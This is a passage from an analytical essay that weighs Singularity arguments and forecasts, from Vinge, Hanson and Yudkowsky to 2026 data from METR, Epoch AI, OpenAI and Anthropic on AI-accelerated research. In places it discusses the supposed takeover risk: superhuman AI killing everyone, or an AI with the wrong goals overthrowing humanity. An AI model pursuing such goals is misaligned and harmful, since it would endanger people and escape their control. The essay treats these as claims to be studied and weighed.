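The comparison supports them only in part. In his letter, which Albert Einstein signed, Szilard did give a rough idea of timing, writing that uranium might become an important source of energy "in the immediate future." He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when he knew of no element that could sustain one. By the summer of 1939, physicists had split uranium and found that this released spare neutrons, which removed the main scientific obstacle. Szilard could do without a curve because he knew roughly which steps remained, but neither Aaronson nor Yudkowsky could say that about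 AI in 2008.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that forecasters have often expected AI too late. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the first truly general AI for 2049. Its prediction moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Skeptics of flight were even further off. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

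However, these are all examples of advances that did happen. Since the 1950s, physicists have expected fusion power within a few decades, and anyone who thought in 1500 that flying machines were far away was right, because they took another four centuries. Ignorance therefore supports a wide range of dates. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to take 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, or 1,000 to 10,000 years, they give it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century.

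A one-in-three chance is too low to justify saying that a Singularity will happen soon, but easily high enough to justify preparing for one. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue for action under uncertainty, so the lack of a date weakens their argument only a little. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who expects a Singularity within decades and relies only on the five premises. Even the case for preparing requires a rough judgment about timing, which the premises alone don't provide.

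### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized a common way of writing about future technology. A sentence begins with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, as if the technology were already on its way. In his clearest example, if doctors could stop people from aging, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

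Richard Jones applied the criticism to molecular nanotechnology in *Against nanoethics*. People start by assuming that nanotechnology might work, conclude that society must prepare for an age of abundance, and then debate how. He thought such debates made the technology seem inevitable before anyone had rigorously tested whether it was likely.

Nordmann distinguished what is physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature allow it, from what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. For example, a computer could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a list that covers every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody could build the list. As an existence proof for AGI, the brain shows only that AGI is physically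 possible.

Even a technology that people have already built may lead nowhere. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, recalled that he had seen men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it." Twelve astronauts walked there between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. Vinge similarly complained in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that launching a kilogram into low orbit still cost between $5,000 and $10,000 in 2007, as it had in 1980. In 1969, someone could have argued that moon bases were possible, that progress would continue and that people would build them once they could. The first two claims were plausible, but the third has not come true after more than half a century.

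An advocate can reply that the moon landings lacked the commercial incentive that drives AI. The United States went to the moon to beat the Soviet Union and lost interest soon after winning. A company can sell an AI program that is only half as capable as a person, whereas half a moon base is useless. Vinge's own suggestions for cheaper spaceflight fit this reply. He wanted governments to offer prizes or guarantee large orders, and he feared that an arms race was the most likely way to make spaceflight cheaper. SpaceX later lowered the launch price to around $3,000 a kilogram with the help of a large commercial market. Spaceflight shows that a possible technology can be delayed for decades if each step doesn't pay for itself. This is a strong objection to a forecast with a deadline, but a weak one to the claim that people will build the technology eventually.

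Nordmann also accused enthusiasts of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and compared the argument to the demand that biologists either prove evolution beyond doubt or let schools teach creationism. The comparison is unfair because Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration.

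Nordmann had a stronger argument when he called ethical concern a scarce resource. People can't prepare for every remote possibility, so someone has to rank them, and that requires at least rough probabilities and dates. Meanwhile, technologies already in use get less attention than they deserve. His example was deep brain stimulation, in which an implant changes a patient's movements or mood at the flick of a switch.

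Nordmann contrasted all this with the public response to global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it down, and nobody called for an ethics of life underwater. By that standard, the Singularity would need the support of a measured trend, which the qualitative argument gives up. Yet Nordmann also distrusted most of the trends that technological optimists measured. For example, people with paralysis could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer in 2002, and 40 bits, or about five letters, by 2006. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at this rate they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the patients were spelling with great effort, and that no trend led from there to anything like speech.

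In 2023 a team at Stanford enabled a woman with paralysis to communicate at 62 words a minute, about 40 percent of the speed of normal conversation. The team trained a neural network to recognize the brain signals she produced when she tried to speak, instead of speeding up the spelling. Nordmann was right that the old trend could not support the forecast, but a different method brought people much closer to the goal than he expected. Refuting a curve therefore does not show that the technology it was used to predict is out of reach.

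The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is an "if" followed by a "then." In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a reviewer for Reason wrote that the two thought AI research would inevitably produce superintelligence, and that they supported this with thought experiments and unexamined premises. But they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop that research, which would be pointless if the result were inevitable. They use the conditional as a reason to keep the "if" from coming true, a use Nordmann approved of for global warming. Nordmann's criticism still applies to one part of their case, because they need evidence about present AI systems to show that the danger is close enough to justify stopping now.

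### A target that moves

Critics of the Singularity often attack the curves, and advocates reply that the curves were never essential. Nordmann argued in 2008 that technology had not even accelerated. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb arrive, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime, apart from computers and reproductive technologies such as the birth-control pill, had mattered much less.

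A reader replied below the article that a history of acceleration was "only supporting evidence, not a necessary condition." The reader thought the real question was whether people could muster enough processing power to create a self-improving AI. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the general trend of acceleration, but it still requires computing power, and the usual reason to expect enough of it is the trend in computing.

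The sociologist Ted Goertzel, Ben Goertzel's father, faulted the skeptics in a 2013 review of the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, writing that many of them attacked straw men. They showed that nobody could prove a Singularity would happen, though none of the contributors had claimed that anyone could. They also aimed much of their criticism at Kurzweil's popular work instead of the more careful essays in the collection. Goertzel found the skeptics most convincing on timing, but thought that this criticism, too, applied more to Kurzweil than to the others.

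Advocates share some of the blame, because they often begin with the curves. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) admitted that he had often introduced the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky's early example, in which artificial engineers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. He came to think this was a mistake, because intelligent newcomers easily found convincing objections to the example and then believed they had refuted the whole idea.

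An advocate who never relied on the curves can ignore criticism of them without changing the argument, but one who used them to set a date can't fairly reject the curves and keep the date, which is roughly what McCabe did in 2008.

Calling the curves "supporting evidence" also has a price. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a Singularity this century, and is 80 percent sure that computing power will keep growing exponentially for the next 20 years. If continued growth would raise the estimate to 55 percent, an end to the growth must lower it to 30 percent, because the two possible results have to average out to the present estimate:

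$$0.8 \times 55 + 0.2 \times 30 = 50$$

An advocate who counts the computing curve as evidence for a Singularity can still believe in one if the curve fails, but with less confidence than before.

Evidence against the qualitative argument itself is harder to specify. A forecast with a date can fail when the date passes, but no amount of waiting can disprove the claim that a Singularity will happen eventually. Vinge did give a range of dates, 2005 to 2030, and in 2007 he joked about old nerds wandering around a retirement home in 2040 and asking where the Singularity was. According to the Long Now Foundation (2004), the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling had already said in 2004 that the idea was showing its age and that the world was still intelligible. That was weak evidence against Vinge's forecast, because his range of dates had not yet begun.

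Observations can still count against individual premises. The first row of the table draws on the symptoms of a failed Singularity that Vinge listed in 2007, and the other rows list possible evidence against the remaining premises.

| Premise | What would count against it | How an advocate could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | Large software projects keep failing, demand for better chips falls, and research on materials stalls | Progress may resume later |
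| The technologies are possible | An accurate simulation of a human brain shows no sign of intelligence | The simulation leaves out something important |
| People will build them | All the major powers enforce a ban for several generations | A single later success would defeat it |
| One route passes the human level | AI matches the best people in every field, then stops improving for decades despite much more research | Biologists may still improve the brain |
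| Superhuman minds change everything | Such minds exist for decades, and old forecasts about human life still work well | The change has not happened yet |

Each reply is reasonable the first time an advocate uses it, but three of the five amount to telling people to wait longer, and an advocate who always says that is no longer predicting anything. The charge of moving the target is therefore fair against advocates who will not name any observation that would lower their confidence, but not against those who accept some of these tests in advance, even if no single test would settle the matter.

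### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how to forecast

In November 2008, Yudkowsky debated Hanson in a series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, including Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008) and Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View*. Yudkowsky imagined replacing the human engineers behind Moore's law with better-designed minds that ran a million times faster. It would count against him if those minds made slower progress than the human engineers, and he wrote that he would be "downright indignant." He predicted that progress would speed up, but did not say by how much or whether it would stay exponential. Computing power might, for example, shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop.

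He recalled that he, like Moravec, used to talk about Moore's law and the date when computers would match the brain's power. He stopped after he realized that such estimates are of little use for predicting a machine that doesn't copy the brain's methods, and that the amount of hardware needed depends on how clever the designer is. From then on he made only qualitative predictions, though he admitted that he had worked out some of his reasons afterward.

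Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds:

- **Problems with precisely predictable parts.** Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch, though nobody had ever flown one there.
- **Problems that resemble many earlier ones.** Someone planning a construction project does better to ask how long similar projects took than to imagine each step, because people tend to overlook what can go wrong.
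- **Problems that are new in kind.** Past cases are a poor guide, and the forecaster can only think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side.

He put machine intelligence in the last group. He accepted extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because people would still be designing the chips. He objected only to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, which Kurzweil had done. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976, when he warned that relationships in past economic data may break down once a government changes its policy, because people change their behavior in response.

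Hanson relied on the history of economic growth, using the same eras of hunting, farming and industry that Bostrom later discussed. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for IEEE Spectrum the same year, he estimated that growth sped up about 250-fold with the change to farming. But he used an industrial doubling time of about 15 years, which made the speedup from farming to industry only about 60-fold.

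He wrote that if another change of this kind happened, the economy would double in between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his factors of 250 and 60 gives a slower range, about three weeks to three months. The week-to-month range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time he used elsewhere.

Hanson estimated when the next change would come by counting how many times each economy had doubled in size. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming took over, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry did. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, which would make the next change overdue. Animal brains, however, doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and by that comparison the next change would come around 2075.

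Hanson's dates have shifted as he changed his methods. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he took historical trends to suggest a move to much faster growth around 2150. By 2004, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he expected it within about seventy years. The series has too few transitions to support a precise date, and Hanson did not put great trust in it. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance of failure at between a quarter and a half.

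Yudkowsky's main complaint was about the choice of examples. He wrote that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category and calling them all "singularities" nearly settled the question in advance. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. The first relies on the fact that everyone else who drank it has died. The second relies on knowing how the poison acts on nerves and muscles, and would work even if nobody had ever drunk it. He wanted a prediction of the second kind for AI.

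Hanson replied that every forecast, including Yudkowsky's, depends on deciding which features of a thing matter. A hammer's texture and color are irrelevant to carrying it, but they matter most if someone wants to hang it on a wall as decoration. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth on many different cases, while Yudkowsky had worked out his ideas about intelligence himself and hardly anyone else had tried to use them.

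Each of them was right about the weakness in the other's method. A trend doesn't show when its causes are about to change, and an account of causes can be persuasive and wrong. Yudkowsky could say which way progress would go when the engineers got much faster, but that wasn't enough to support his boldest forecast, that a single AI might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this a chance of less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky to give it more than 10 percent. The size and suddenness of the change depend on how much each improvement helps with the next, so the argument again relies on hidden assumptions about growth, as Thorstad objects.

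Their positions were also closer than their argument over method suggests. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the change Hanson expected as gradual, with each new technology helping people invent the next. But Hanson thought that if the change resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy might be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

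Hanson did not rely on the trend alone either. He argued that the next change would have to affect nearly everything people produce, and that only a replacement for human labor could do so, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10 percent of the US economy. As in his 1998 model, copies of machines no smarter than a trained worker would be enough to speed up growth. He noted that this conclusion did not depend on how quickly machine intelligence arrived or improved.

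That argument is qualitative, though it comes from Hanson, the economist who had pressed hardest for evidence from past growth. It could also do without the fourth premise, because it needs only machines as capable as people. Hanson took his dates and the size of the speedup from the trend, and used the account of labor to explain what might cause the speedup.

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a way to combine the two methods. He listed many cases of growth and found that some were exponential, some linear and some nearly stalled, so anyone could find a precedent for the curve they preferred. He wanted a causal model that fitted all the cases. For chess programs, such a model would include the work of programmers as well as computing power. Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with special chess chips, but about a decade later Deep Rybka 3, running on an ordinary desktop computer, was rated some 500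 points higher, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in its favor. A forecaster who watched only the hardware would have missed most of that improvement.

### If nobody can foresee what follows

Vinge's version of the argument has a problem that better data could not solve. In 2007 he wrote that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, and that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. If so, even the people arguing for the Singularity cannot say much about what it would bring.

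The first four premises survive, because they concern what happens up to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The fifth, that life will change so much that earlier models of the future stop working, survives only in part. If the future is unknowable, those models are unreliable, but it doesn't follow that life will change. Superhuman minds might lose interest in people and leave them alone, and nobody could rule that out in advance. Strong unpredictability therefore weakens the claim that a radical break will follow. It also rules out both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction.

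In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Bostrom pointed out that people who really believed the future was unknowable would have no reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. He expected the builders' values to shape the result, so he thought forecasters who could list the likely values could also list the main kinds of future. He wrote that a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible was implausible only because it was hard to see why anyone would build it. He assumed that the builders would not make a serious mistake, an assumption that later writers on AI have considered much less safe.

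Hanson rejected Vinge's 1993 comparison with goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think in abstractions at all, whereas people can, and already have sciences of the mind that apply to many kinds of minds besides their own. Groups of people also understand and manage things too complex for any one person. He saw the future fading into "a fog of possibilities, as usual," rather than hidden behind a wall.

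Aaronson added an argument from the theory of computation. Beyond a fairly low threshold, every known design for a computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory, so none can solve kinds of problems that the others never could. If minds are similar, a superhuman mind might be one that thinks 10,000 times faster than we do. It would experience a year in about 53 minutes, and people could follow its history only "in extreme slow motion." This is a good reason to doubt that such a mind would be incomprehensible in principle, but it helps forecasters less, because people would understand the events long after they happened.

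The argument loses little if it claims only a milder form of unpredictability. In 1998 Vinge said only that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than before, and an advocate can accept that and still make a few confident predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, decline to say when superhuman AI will arrive but predict that it will kill everyone. They could not make that prediction if the behavior of superhuman minds were completely unknowable. A Lawfare review of their book argued that they had not settled how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The book's conclusion depends on the answers to those questions, so nobody can dismiss them by appealing to a limit on human foresight.

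Goertzel asked what people could usefully decide without knowing what a Transcension would be like. He described three possibilities: there might be many outcomes, depending on how people brought the change about; everything might reach the same final state whatever they did; or humanity might join an order of minds that already existed elsewhere and hardly affect it. People would have to decide whether to have a Transcension at all and, if their choices could change the result, which kind to aim for. Goertzel had no idea how likely each possibility was, but he thought it would be foolish not to try to imagine the results.

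## How the two arguments have fared as forecasts

By December 2026 the Singularity had not happened. AI programs had solved famous mathematical problems and were doing part of the research on their own successors. But as Benjamin Todd (2026) pointed out that October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, they had not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. Several advocates had given dates for the Singularity, and some of those dates had passed.

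### The dated predictions

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported on a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The table compares the respondents' view with the forecasts of individual advocates.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, and the event itself between 2005 and 2030 | The first is doubtful, the second still open |
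| Yudkowsky | 1998 | Superhuman AI within five years, given a brain's computing power and a Manhattan Project | Nobody ran the project |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029, and the Singularity comes in 2045 | Ahead of schedule on the test |
| Goertzel | 2006 | A Singularity within ten years, if people really tried | Missed, unless nobody really tried |
| AGI-09 survey | 2009 | Human-level AI around the middle of the century, perhaps sooner | Still open |

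Vinge's thirty-year forecast covered only the means of creating superhuman intelligence. A defender could say that neural networks and very large computers gave people the means by 2023, but that defense holds only if someone later uses them to create a superhuman mind. His range of dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence is easier to judge. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and the range runs until 2030.

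Kurzweil's forecast of when a machine would pass the Turing test has held up well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test with five-minute conversations. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor has stricter rules, including two-hour interviews.

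The reasoning behind the date held up less well. Computing power per dollar fell far short of Kurzweil's projection for 2025, and the software did not come from models of the brain. If he wins the bet, that will be only modest evidence for his method.

Yudkowsky made his forecast in a 1998 reply to Hanson, and it depended on a project that never took place. The nearest thing to a test came in the 2020s, when AI companies started spending money on the scale of the Manhattan Project and had much more computing power than most estimates for a brain. By late 2026 their machines beat mathematicians at some very hard problems but were not superhuman at science and technology in general. On that evidence, his forecast of five years was too short, though not by a huge margin. The companies made this progress by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, so it is weak evidence about whether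 Yudkowsky could have succeeded with his own approach.

Goertzel's forecast had a condition too. He called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity," and at the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had seven years left. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event, noted the caveat that it would take ten years only if people really tried. He ended by asking for money and C++ programmers. Ten years passed without a Singularity, but the forecast can hardly be proved wrong, because Goertzel could fairly say that nobody had made the effort.

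The AGI-09 survey covered four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. Respondents disagreed about the order of the first three. One thought Nobel-quality science would come before the Turing test, because a machine that good would have to hide its superiority to pass for a person. Another suspected that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without a child's intelligence. Programs learned to chat convincingly before they did outstanding research, and their language skills outpaced their other abilities.

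Other AI researchers had been much more skeptical. Goertzel and colleagues cite a 2006 conference poll on when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Most respondents were academics who did not work on AGI. Forty-one percent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. Progress since then fits the AGI-09 answers better. But people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be optimists, so their answers may have been closer because of their optimism rather than because they knew more.

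### How much computing power mattered

The AGI-09 respondents' forecasts about funding were less accurate. Asked what an extra $100 billion a year would do for AGI research, most expected no big benefit. Many thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. One wrote that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment," and several feared that so much money would slow research. They were probably sincere, since they stood to gain from more funding.

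Companies then found that neural networks kept improving when trained with more computing power. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program that began the boom in neural networks. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a speculative figure of about $10^{27}$ operations for that model. That figure fits the long-term trend that Epoch AI has measured.

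If the figure is right, training compute grew two-billion-fold in about thirteen and a half years, doubling every five months. Kurzweil's forecast required computing power per dollar to double at that pace between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s.

Cheaper computation accounts for only a small part of this growth. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards that together cost about $1,000, the budget on which Moravec and Kurzweil based their charts. Thirteen years later, the same budget bought about 16 times as much computing power at standard precision and about 250 times as much at the lowest precision. Those gains amount to between 4 and 8 of the 31 doublings. Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

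The people who based their forecasts on hardware trends were right that computing power would matter a great deal, but their price charts left out how much companies would spend on it. Companies came to spend billions of dollars on a single model, partly because customers paid for the results. According to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026.

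This also limits how far anyone can extend the trend. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model can't spend a million times more, because that would be about nine times the world economy's yearly output. Once budgets stop growing so fast, training compute will grow more slowly unless chips improve much faster than they have.

New designs also mattered, from the transformer to the reasoning models of 2024, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that, within the same few months, models used more computing power for each answer and developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Reasoning models then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The respondents who expected progress to depend on new ideas were therefore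 partly right, but the best ideas were often ways to use more computing power.

### Timing AI by the size of the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on the computing power of the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra updated the method for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She estimated the brain's computing power at about $10^{15}$ operations per second and asked how much computing power it would take to train a comparable neural network.

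She considered six ways of answering. The lowest estimate was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which is about $10^{24}$ operations, or $10^{15}$ per second for thirty years (about $10^9$ seconds). The highest was all the computation that nervous systems have done in the course of evolution, which she put at about $10^{41}$ operations. She then estimated when someone could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date for AI that would transform the world was about 2050.

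Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main objection, which had led him to give up such estimates years earlier, was that an AI need not use computation the way a brain does. He compared the approach to arguing that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because that is what a brain runs on. AI also needs less computing power as researchers learn more, and nobody can say how much less it will need by a given year.

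There was also historical evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In 1988 Moravec had used the same kind of comparison to predict humanlike intelligence in supercomputers by about 2010. Yudkowsky also pointed out that forecasters tend to put AGI about thirty years ahead whatever the year, and Cotra's median was thirty years ahead too. He gave no date, though he suspected that AGI would arrive before Cotra's median.

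Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the comparison mainly to set bounds. He reasoned that if even a very wasteful method would be affordable within a few decades, AGI probably won't take much longer. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040.

Readers were still citing the essay when Astral Codex Ten published a retrospective on her forecast. One comment thread is titled "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as today's models, getting there takes 20 years when effective compute grows fourfold a year, but 12 when it grows tenfold. One commenter suspected that social pressure had pushed estimates toward later dates, but admitted this was hard to test.

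Yudkowsky was right that comparisons with the brain could not predict when AGI would arrive. OpenAI used more than Cotra's lowest figure of $10^{24}$ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, without reaching AGI. The next figures were so far apart that almost any outcome would have fitted one of them. But Karnofsky's looser use of the method withstands this criticism fairly well, because growth in computing power did give a reason to expect rapid progress when many AI researchers expected little.

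### Curves of what AI can do

Since 2025, forecasters have relied less on charts of hardware and more on charts of what AI programs can do. This avoids the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument, which is inferring a level of intelligence from a number of calculations per second.

The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

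$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, since a model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

A model that succeeds only half the time is not very reliable. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time at four-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only at tasks of about ten minutes. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, but not 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure those.

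METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon in METR's original data doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the recent trend looked much faster. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post about the update, estimates growth of about a factor of 10 a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

Its author had good reason to expect the pace to fall again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been raising the share of their computing power that went to reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 1 percent to 50 percent gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much computing power on the same total budget, but the share can at most double after that.

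In May 2026 METR warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon was 16 hours then, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in mid-2030 at the old rate and in mid-2028 at the new one, two years earlier. Neither date is a forecast for AGI, because nobody knows what horizon AGI requires.

A long horizon may also overstate what a model can do. METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and the people METR timed came to each task with little background, like a new hire. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of a computer running a test. The chart is least certain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By November 2026 its researchers were still struggling to measure capabilities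 as they improved, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI describes the statistical model it used for a similar index of mathematics:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of a question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates these together so that it can compare models that took different tests.

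The formula also explains why progress on a single test often looks sudden. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best models solved less than 2 percent of them in late 2024. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. If all the problems were equally hard, the rise from 2 to 40 percent would take slightly more improvement in ability than the rise from 40 to 94. Todd blames some of his forecasting errors on overlooking this. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10 to 20.

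Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If GPT-5 was on that trend, a model from November 2026 would score about 168. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, and Epoch reported soon afterward that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

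One strong model doesn't prove that the trend has changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discussed a similar jump by Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. The jump might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have made the model unusually large. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times bigger. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some future progress and could not keep producing such jumps this way.

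In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress, by fitting each curve to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the later data. One of the curves was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, and a pair of straight lines, with a steeper one for reasoning models, described it best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine how fast progress would be from then on. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no other tools, showed no acceleration.

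The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch warned that AI progress might not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. These curves are better evidence about AI than the price of a computer is, but they are weakest as evidence about the work that is hardest to grade.

### AI programs that do AI research

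When Good and Vinge wrote, there was almost no direct evidence that intelligence can improve itself. By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish some. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released on November 18, 2026, reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks that employees give them. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
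|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents may not have improved quite as much as these figures suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so employees may simply have learned what to delegate. Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex code for running finished models.

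In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. On average, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, eleven times as much as before. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop." They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

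Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude, which it estimated at 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The company's engineers also produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

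An intelligence explosion depends on whether all this activity makes the models improve faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's main finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

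METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative."

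The two sets of figures from Anthropic are also hard to reconcile. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old speed, research would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's main estimate implies a speedup from AI of about 1.7, even after excluding the fifth of the gain that METR attributed to other causes. Either the agents also made people better at the rest of the work, or they did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or METR's estimate is too high.

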